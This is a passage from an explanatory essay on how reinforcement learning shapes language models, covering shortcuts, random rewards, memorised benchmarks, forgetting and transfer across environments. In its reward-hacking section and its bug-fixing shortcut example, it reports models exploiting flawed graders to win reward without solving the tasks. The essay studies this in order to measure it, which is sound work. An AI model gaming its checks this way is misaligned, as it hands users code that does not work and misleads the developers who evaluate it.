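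These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the essay acknowledges, and many of the bits in web text are useless to a user, such as those that encode the exact wording of a hasty comment. A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), adds that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered. It speculates that this is possible because every bit in RL concerns success at the task, while most bits in pretraining concern something else. This would also explain why RL sharply improves the chosen task but has little effect on most others. The post also argues that pretraining doesn't generalise far either and only seems to because it covers so much, which is the objection Patel put to Sutskever.

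Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed that a very small change to a model can raise its score. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning (RL) method, to train only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. They argue that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that supervised fine-tuning gives the model no signal about which details matter. In RL, they argue, anything unrelated to the reward tends to cancel out over repeated attempts.

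The model must already have known how to do arithmetic, because 208 bits are too few to encode it. Morris and colleagues suspect that training mostly changed the model's style, for example by making its answers longer. Part of the gain may instead reflect how the test was run. The paper also lists 88.2 per cent for the same model on the same test before this training, in results taken from another team, which suggests that the starting score depends heavily on the test setup. All the tests were in mathematics, and Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many adjustable numbers to do as well.

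Even a few bits of information could produce a broad change by switching on a habit that helps everywhere, such as checking one's work. But the grade doesn't indicate which of the model's habits led to the pass.

### Why a shortcut can win first

Many strategies can earn the same reward, and RL can reinforce only those the model already tries. Suppose a model fixing bugs uses a shortcut in 40 per cent of attempts, changing whichever line the error message names. This earns an average reward of 0.85, because most bugs in the training tasks are on that line. In 2 per cent of attempts it uses a general method and traces the cause through the program, which earns 0.95. Its other attempts earn 0.10.

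In a simple model of selection, a strategy with share $x$ and reward $r$ grows at the rate

$$x\,(r - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all attempts, here 0.417. The shortcut grows at 0.40 × 0.433, or 0.173, and the general method at 0.02 × 0.533, or 0.011. The shortcut therefore gains share about 16 times as fast. Relative to its size, though, the general method grows faster, at 0.533 against 0.433, and it eventually overtakes.

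The table shows the three shares over time, in arbitrary units. The last column is based on assumed success rates on unfamiliar projects: 20 per cent for the shortcut, 90 per cent for the general method and 10 per cent for everything else.

| Time | Shortcut | General method | Everything else | Training reward | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2% | 58% | 0.42 | 16% |
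| 5 | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.83 | 25% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | under 1% | 0.86 | 28% |
| 20 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0.88 | 39% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 | 55% |
| 50 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 0.94 | 82% |

The training reward doubles by time 5, then rises by only 0.07 over the next 25 units. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar projects comes after the curve flattens, and a developer who stopped training at that point would ship a model that uses the shortcut nine times in ten.

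Training stops too early if it ends before the general method catches up, at time

$$t = \frac{\ln(x_s/x_g)}{r_g - r_s}$$

where $s$ stands for the shortcut and $g$ for the general method. Here that is ln 20 / 0.10, or about 30. If the general method earned only 0.02 more than the shortcut, it would take 150. If the two earned the same, the general method would never catch up, however long training went on. Adding tasks on which the shortcut fails works much better than patience. If they cut its reward to 0.50, the general method would catch up at about 6.7.

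Real training can suppress rare strategies more than this simple model does. A group of eight attempts has an 85 per cent chance of containing no use of the general method, so chance can keep it from growing. Some developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. In the simple model, a penalty of weight $\beta$ makes the shares settle permanently at the values they would have reached at time $1/\beta$ without it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is time 10, when the shortcut still has 88 per cent. But real strategies share skills, and practising the shortcut might teach the language model something that the general method needs.

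### How random rewards raised a score

A strategy can also spread when the reward is unrelated to success. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards. Rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often raised its MATH-500 score by 27.1 points. Rewarding only answers known to be wrong raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer inside the box the instructions ask for raised it by 13.8.

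Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because many were close to right and came from mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards are harder to explain, since they push every behaviour up and down equally on average. The explanation is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at 0.50 has a band from 0.40 to 0.60. If it drifts below the band, GRPO discards further pushes down but still applies pushes up, and above the band it does the reverse. A token that starts at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, this token can fall below its band but never rise above it, so clipping only ever pushes it up. Likely tokens therefore become more likely, whatever the grader rewards. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer raised the score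 reliably.

This model was already likely to write Python code, which happened to be useful. Before RL, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Random rewards pushed the share of answers with code above 95 per cent. Making each answer begin with a sentence about solving the problem in Python produced much of the same gain without training, raising the score by 15 points.

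The same sentence cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent, and random rewards generally failed to help Llama or the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo 2, neither of which had a comparable habit to amplify. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code first rose and then fell as its reasoning in words improved, which suggests that training did more than amplify the habit. The 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues states that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

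### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation, that Qwen had memorized test problems. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. In one case, the models received a shorter fragment of a problem about how many whole numbers above 1 meet a condition, cut off before the condition was given. A related Qwen model supplied the missing condition, about a power of 2, and answered correctly, while Llama made up a different question.

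On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model was released, the model's rate of exact completion fell to zero and its rate of correct answers fell to 2 per cent. This is strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining text.

Memory may explain the gains from random rewards, but the evidence is not conclusive. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and training on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. But long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the team had to replace pass-or-fail grading with partial credit for close answers. AIME 2025 is a fairer comparison because its contest problems were written after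 the models' training data ended. On that test, the flawed graders tried by Shao and colleagues changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Both explanations are probably right in part. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by reciting memorised answers. But when they retold the problems as different stories, it stopped writing code, so its habit of writing code depended on the wording and was not a general skill.

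Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links the effect of clipping to how varied the model's choices are. It also argues that the problems it used for training were not in Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't rule out leaked test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers of the network as the source of memorised answers, but it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. A model that had started writing more code would produce the same pattern.

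Developers can check their RL tasks for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This check cannot rule out leaks in the base model's pretraining text, where Wu's evidence suggests they occur. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that test information can also leak through repeated use of the same test. A developer who tries fifty training recipes and keeps the one that scores best has fitted the model slightly to the benchmark, even if the model never trained on its questions.

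### Practice for the test

Models can also score higher by practising the kind of question a benchmark asks, even if none of its questions have leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), and do not consider it cheating. Newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of pretraining computation. But when the researchers gave every model the same practice on relevant questions before testing, old and new models followed the same trend.

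The study predates most of today's reasoning models, so it is not evidence about whether they have improved since. But it does explain why a comparison between two models can mislead even when both scores were obtained honestly. If one developer included a million multiple-choice questions in its training data and the other included none, some of the gap in scores comes from practice with such questions. Olmo 3's mid-training text, which includes questions made from Reddit discussions, would have this effect.

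Sometimes the gain comes only from the prompt's format. Base models have had little training on chat templates, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Wu and colleagues found that adding a template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of the apparent improvement from RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored what the model could already do without the template. Shao and colleagues substantially raised the same model's score before RL by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt. Anyone measuring a gain from RL should therefore test the base model with the prompt that suits it best, or the gain will include points the base model lost to a bad prompt.

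### When the grader is wrong

Regrading a model's existing attempts with a stricter grader tests directly for reward hacking. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI describes about 750 coding problems it built for this purpose. Each problem has a secure grader and a grader with one of 26 kinds of known weakness. In one kind, the grader computes the expected result from the same inputs it gives the model's program, so the program can change them to inputs whose results it knows. The difference between the two graders' scores measures how much of the reward the model got without solving the problems.

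RL produced hacking less easily than the team expected. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly unless they were prompted to look for weaknesses. In one run, the gap between the graders grew only a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the weaker grader's tests missed, rather than from hacking. In both cases, the user gets a program that scores well but doesn't work.

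The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 weaknesses and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for weaknesses, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS each exploited about 35 per cent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent, while Qwen exploited less than 5 per cent. The same flawed grader could therefore inflate one model's score far more than another's. These experiments were small and don't show how often large commercial models hack, but they are a good reason to regrade a sample of attempts before believing a gain. A model that learns to hack may also behave differently in other settings.

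### What RL leaves intact

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce narrow skills, and in some respects the problem is worse than with RL. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar parts. For instance, a model that had learned "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" might have to carry out "jump twice and turn left". On commands longer than those in training, a Llama model scored 11.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 18.5 per cent after pass-or-fail RL. RL's advantage on the other tests was smaller, mostly between 1 and 4 points. When the fine-tuned models failed, they often reproduced a pattern from training.

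Training with a more detailed grader, which gave credit for correct parts and structure, worked about as well overall as training with a pass-or-fail grader, so one bit or less of feedback per attempt was enough for some generalisation. However, the RL models had extra training, because the researchers fine-tuned them before adding RL. The improvement was also mainly in the first answer, and with more attempts the models that were only fine-tuned did about as well as the RL models.

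In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best evidence that RL preserves a model's other abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, an RL method. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, instruction following and programming. They repeated this with dozens of training settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. RL left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them. In the mathematics experiment, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss in those abilities.

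Their explanation is that RL stays closer to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The base model gives A 60 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and a wrong answer 20 per cent. RL removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in proportion, so the new model gives A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent, and diverges from the base model by 0.32 bits. Fine-tuning the base model on examples that always give B produces a model that diverges by 2.32 bits. Both models always answer correctly, but the fine-tuned one has changed far more than accuracy required.

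In the language-model experiments, the divergence on the new task, calculated in the opposite direction, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96 per cent in a small image-recognition experiment. RL seems to cause less forgetting because the model learns from its own attempts. A model that only imitated its own successes forgot as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained on other models' right and wrong answers forgot as much as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. In the image experiment, the team could work out which correct labels lay closest to the original model, and fine-tuning on those beat RL. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

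*RL's Razor* makes it less likely that RL narrows a model by damaging its other skills, at least after training on a single task of this size. The paper gives no such evidence against narrow gains, and staying close to the original model can even make gains narrower. If the shortcut and the general method in the bug-fixing example both earned full marks and everything else earned nothing, the perfect-scoring model closest to the original would still use the shortcut 20 times as often as the general method. It would pass every training task and use the shortcut 95 per cent of the time.

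## How far training in one environment carries over to others

RL may leave a model's other abilities mostly intact, as Shenfeld's team found, but do little to improve them. Premise 4 of Sutskever's argument, that models generalise poorly from what they practise, is about this lack of improvement. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to buy goods on a simulated shopping site raised its score there from 28.6 to 86.5, but raised its scores in four other environments by less than 5 points on average.

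### Three distances

Whether a model has generalised depends on how far the test is from the training, and it helps to keep three distances apart:

- The model may face a new task in the same environment, such as buying a lamp on the site where it practised buying shoes.
- It may face a new environment that calls for similar skills. Answering questions with a search engine involves different commands and results from shopping, but a well-chosen query helps in both.
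- It may face a different domain, such as law or mathematics, with its own knowledge and its own way of reasoning.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that much of the evidence that RL generalises comes from new tasks that closely resemble the training tasks, as shopping on eBay resembles shopping on Amazon. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open research on training agents (models that act over many steps) uses a single domain and reports gains there.

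Within one environment, gains carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on the hard ones raised it to 81.4. Across five environments, training on easy tasks produced between 64 and 94 per cent of the improvement on hard tasks that training on hard tasks did. Much of what the model learns is probably how the environment works, such as which commands it accepts and what its replies mean, and this is the same for easy and hard tasks.

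Some studies test models both on variations of their training environments and on new environments. *LatentGym* (2026) uses small games such as Hangman and changes their hidden rules. Training usually helped under rules not used in training, and models trained on three games earned 14 per cent more reward on a fourth than the untrained model did. *Connect the Dots* (2026) found improvement on larger maps and longer sequences of tasks in the training domains, but only "a certain degree" of generalisation to new domains.

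### From one environment to four others

Xi and colleagues used five text environments. In WebShop, the model searches a shopping site and buys the item that best fits a request. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft, it crafts items from Minecraft recipes. In ALFWorld, it types commands to act in a simulated house, such as to open a fridge or heat a potato. In BabyAI, it finds and picks up objects in a grid of rooms.

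Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were each trained with GRPO in just one of five environments, then tested in all five. The held-in change is the gain in the training environment, and the held-out change is the average gain in the other four. All figures are points on a 100-point scale, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Trained on | 3B, held-in | 3B, held-out | 7B, held-in | 7B, held-out | 7B, held-out as share of held-in |
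|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 | 8% |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 | 40% |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 | 14% |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 | 5% |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 | −15% |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 | 8% |

SearchQA has the highest share mainly because the model improved so little at SearchQA itself. The larger model was no better than the smaller one at transferring its gains to other environments.

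Even the average gain of 3.4 points overstates how well training carries over, because most of it comes from one test, BabyAI. Scores there rose by 10.6 points on average when the 7B model was trained in another environment. The gains were 4.2 points in TextCraft and 3.9 in WebShop, while SearchQA scores hardly changed and ALFWorld scores fell by 1.4. Without BabyAI, the average held-out gain is under 2 points. Xi and colleagues think that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. Mistakes are much harder to correct in ALFWorld, which answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens" and doesn't indicate what went wrong.

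The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar and got irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the important details and chose the right item. Some environments developed this skill less well. A model trained in ALFWorld, for example, kept repeating nearly the same search in SearchQA until it ran out of turns.

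Training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's score on WebShop, a shopping environment, from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop does not, so Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list. That is plausible, but the 3B model was trained with the same lists and its WebShop score nearly doubled, from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model's scores also rose slightly in ALFWorld and TextCraft, which don't list actions either. The drop in WebShop may therefore have had another cause, and it might not recur in another training run.

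Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort the failed attempts by type. In WebShop, 4.3 per cent of failures by models trained there involved forgetting or contradicting something earlier in the attempt, compared with 21.9 per cent of failures by models trained elsewhere. So models struggle in a new environment partly because they lose track of unfamiliar pages, as well as because they don't know the right commands.

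### Training in several environments

Even if training in one environment helps a model little in others, the model could still learn them one by one if it does not forget the earlier ones. To test this, Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered the model's score in the first environment by only about 2 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

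Training first in another environment led to a higher final score in the second environment in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and the average final score was 2.3 points lower than from training in the second environment alone. For example, a model trained first in ALFWorld reached 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained only in BabyAI. The paper nevertheless describes the final scores as matching or exceeding those from training in the second environment alone. The earlier training may still have helped the model learn faster.

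Models lost skills more easily when they had acquired them without practice. Training in TextCraft had raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. Training in ALFWorld and then in WebShop lowered the BabyAI score to 49.7, far below the untrained model's 67.0. A developer who tests a model only in the environments used to train it would miss both losses.

Xi and colleagues then trained models in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks randomly mixed. Sequential training gave similar results to mixed training whatever the order, though models forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Because the models had practised everything in the test, these results are encouraging for developers who can build the environments their users need, but they are not evidence that the models would cope with a sixth environment.

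### Why a box puzzle beat a simulated house

Liu and colleagues found that training in one environment usually made models worse in others. They used ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, which left nothing to measure, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then ran 150 steps of RL in one environment, repeating each experiment three times.

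| Trained with RL on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve held-out success rates fell after training in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They call an environment good for generalisation if training there does less harm elsewhere. Sokoban was better than ALFWorld by that standard, since the model trained on it scored higher in both WebShop (34.0 versus 30.5) and SciWorld (13.0 versus 10.0). The SciWorld result is surprising because SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve typing commands to handle objects in rooms, while Sokoban is an abstract grid. Realism and resemblance therefore seem to be poor guides to which training environments do less harm elsewhere.

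Liu and colleagues propose that two properties matter more. The first is how much information the model has to read at each step, measured in characters. Sokoban's descriptions average 3,114 characters and ALFWorld's 1,572. The second is how much planning a task needs, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50. Sokoban averages 44.0 steps, SciWorld 43.5, ALFWorld 42.0 and WebShop 33.9. They think that when an environment requires the model to find the relevant details and plan ahead, the model is less able to rely on shallow tricks that work only there.

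With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking about as well. The planning measure also barely distinguishes ALFWorld from SciWorld, and it partly reflects how often the starting model fails. A simpler explanation is that the model changed most in ALFWorld, where it improved by 60.6 points, and so lost the most elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the training in Sokoban, which raised the improvement there to 68.4 points. The Sokoban-trained model still scored higher than the ALFWorld-trained one in WebShop, by 36.9 to 30.5, but it no longer led in SciWorld. The amount of learning therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

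A more direct test was to make the descriptions longer without changing the tasks. In half of the training runs, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. They started from either the fine-tuned model or a version that had received only 20 steps of RL in WebShop. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 were higher than without the added details, 3 were lower and 1 was the same. The fine-tuned model benefited most when it trained in WebShop, where the details raised its ALFWorld score from 17.0 to 25.8. Adding details is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss in held-out performance, but this was the only one of the 15 scores that ended up higher than before this training.

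Fine-tuning before RL strongly affected which skills the model kept. The fine-tuning covered WebShop but not Sokoban. During RL in Sokoban, the fine-tuned model's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0, while the score of the version without this fine-tuning fell from 34.4 to 15.0. During RL in WebShop, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0, while the other version's held steady at about 12.5. Liu and colleagues treat this fine-tuning as a kind of mid-training and conclude that it protects the skills it covers but harms those it leaves out.

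Training before RL can also increase how much carries over to other environments. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to predict both its commands and the terminal output they would produce, then trained it with RL on terminal tasks. When tested on editing code in six languages, the model scored 4.2 points higher than one that had learned to predict only the commands, although it had trailed other versions before RL. Learning how an environment responds may give RL a more general starting point.

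Reasoning in words before each action also seemed to protect models' performance in other environments. After training in ALFWorld, the fine-tuned model succeeded in WebShop 30.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and 1.0 per cent without it. Training in Sokoban without reasoning raised the Sokoban score by 60.7 points, compared with 35.7 with reasoning, but led to lower scores in all three other environments. A model that acts without reasoning first can apparently learn patterns that work very well in one environment but not in others. Liu and colleagues also turned reasoning off in the tests, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training.

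Both studies trained models in ALFWorld and tested them on WebShop, with opposite results. The training raised the WebShop score of Xi's 7B model from 28.6 to 34.3 but lowered that of Liu's fine-tuned model from 38.3 to 30.5. The studies used different model families and scored WebShop differently. Liu's model had also just been fine-tuned for three of its four tests, so it had new, specific skills to lose, whereas Xi's had only its general abilities. If that explains the difference, Liu's result is more relevant to commercial models, because developers have usually trained them on many kinds of task before the latest round of RL.

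### From mathematics to law

Training may carry over more in single-turn reasoning, where the model reads a question and writes one answer, because there are no commands to learn. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model using only mathematics problems. Its average score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 in mathematics, from about 30 to 51 in other reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine), and from 45.7 to 53.2 on tasks such as conversation and following instructions. A version fine-tuned on another model's worked solutions also improved in reasoning, but its average on conversation, instruction following and similar tasks fell to 21.1.

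Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 open models with their versions before RL. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points in others, although the change outside the training domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24 across models. In a controlled experiment, they trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, code or fields that depend on knowledge. None of the three improved significantly outside its own domain. Training in mathematics did help with code, but the mathematics and code versions both got worse at a group of tests covering law, medicine and finance. As training in mathematics continued, the gap between gains inside and outside the domain widened before levelling off.

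The starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Hu's small model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Huan's model had only learned to predict text, so RL also had to teach it to answer questions in the expected way, which helps on almost any test. Two-thirds of Huan's improvement on other reasoning tasks came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Fine-tuning raised the same score to nearly 70, so the base model had probably been failing for a reason that any training could fix.

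In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran RL with programming problems on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Its score on zebra puzzles, which require deducing who lives in which house from a list of clues, rose from 0.3 to 31.2. The model had most likely learned how to present an answer rather than reasoning skills that carried over from code to logic, because the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5 before any RL and only 32.1 after the same training.

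Prompt format can make a model seem to lack a skill it has, or to have one it lacks. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on another kind of logic puzzle. It scored 69.0 on MATH-500 before training. Afterwards it scored 73.2 with the prompt template used in training and 1.8 with Qwen's usual template. A researcher could therefore report either a small gain in mathematics or a near-total loss, depending on the template.

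### Why mathematics gains from almost anything

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles come in 36 types. The table shows the change in accuracy on each test, in points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
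|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for the puzzles. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found the same asymmetry across six domains, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training in other domains, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output mostly improved only with training in the same domain.

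Both teams suggest that pretraining is the cause. Qwen's developers trained it on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so it has already learned the methods for those subjects, and nearly any RL can make it use them more reliably. Logic puzzles and complicated tables are rarer in the pretraining data, so the model still has to learn the methods for them, and it can do so only by training on such problems. This explanation fits Shao's team's finding that random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score, and Zhang's team's finding that RL failed in settings almost absent from pretraining.

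In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated games. The model soon stopped improving at the games, but its algebra score rose from 23.8 to 45.6. The games could hardly have taught it algebra, so it must already have had most of that ability. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score even more, by 29.1 points, but training on algebra or games didn't help with ARC, a set of puzzles about hidden rules in coloured grids. Training on generated mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points and that of a Llama model of the same size by 1.1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that the same mathematics training changed the scores of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks.

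Still, neither Cheng nor Yang measured how much of each subject was in the pretraining text, which Alibaba has not published. Some of the results also have other possible explanations. In Yang's experiment, the model started at about 10 per cent on a multiple-choice science test where guessing gets 25, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it reached 19.6 per cent, which is still worse than guessing and is weak evidence of what it knows about science. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out gains from learning the answer format by training until scores levelled off and by checking the pattern on the larger model, which was better at following instructions from the start. The pattern held, so format is unlikely to be the full explanation.

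Difficulty may also affect how much a skill benefits from training in other domains. Cheng and colleagues found that easy mathematics and programming tests benefited readily from other domains, while AIME and a harder programming test benefited much less. If pretraining coverage of a subject were all that mattered, hard mathematics problems should have benefited too. A model may know enough elementary mathematics for RL in any domain to improve its performance, yet need RL on mathematics itself for the hardest problems, just as it needs RL on logic to improve at logic. Researchers could settle this by pretraining several models on different amounts of logic and tabular data, then giving them identical RL.

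The difficulty of training problems also affects performance in other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues used only harder mathematics problems for RL instead of the full range, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but accuracy on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, fell from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent. Developers who remove easy tasks because a model can already solve them may therefore weaken it in other subjects without seeing the decline on their main benchmark.

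The order of training mattered much more in Yang's experiments than in Xi's. Training on mathematics and then science gave final scores of 83.3 per cent in mathematics and 40.8 in science. The reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4, so the later training in mathematics erased much of the earlier gain in science. With three domains, the logic score was 87.3 per cent after one sequence and 63.8 after another, even though the second ended with logic. Mixing the three domains gave a logic score of 95.4. RL evidently can cause considerable forgetting in some sequences of subjects, despite its reputation for causing little.

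### Larger models and longer training

Nearly all these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family. The runs were short, often a few hundred steps on several thousand problems. A frontier model has learned far more before RL begins, so it may have more general strategies for RL to strengthen. The experiments give little evidence that transfer increases with model size. Xi's 7B model showed no more transfer than the 3B one, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more inside the training domain than outside it. But both comparisons cover a small range of sizes.

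The best evidence from a large model comes from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). Researchers used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model already specialised in programming, on 1,700 tasks built by experts. It improved by 4.7 to 20.0 points on all six outside benchmarks, three of which appeared only after the team had collected its training data. It also improved with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) that it had never used in training. It completed 5 of 20 projects that take several hours, up from 1, and its median number of steps on one benchmark fell from 150 to 98.

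This is much better transfer than Xi or Liu observed, and it is evidence against any version of premise 4 in which practice helps only on near-copies of the training tasks. However, every benchmark involved programming, and the researchers note that the training tasks and reward favoured each of the habits that improved. A model that learns to check its work before finishing one coding job can use the same habit on the next. The published evidence on whether such habits carry over to other domains, such as drafting contracts, still comes almost entirely from small models.

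## Whether more and more varied environments produce broader ability

If training in one environment helps little in others, developers can add more environments or find a way for models to learn more from each one, as Patel suggested to Sutskever. Most published work adds environments, partly because language models can now write them. *Agent World Model* (2026), for example, describes software that generated 1,000 environments, covering areas such as shopping, social media, finance and travel.

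### What counts as a new environment

Papers on "environment scaling" often increase quite different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three:

- Trajectory scaling means more attempts at the same tasks, such as buying the same pair of shoes 64 times instead of 8.
- Task scaling means new goals under the same rules, such as buying lamps as well as shoes.
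- Environment scaling means new rules. The model might have different commands, the commands might have different effects, or the model might see different information or feedback.

They count two environments $E$ and $E'$ as different only if a model could tell them apart by acting in them:

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\;P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

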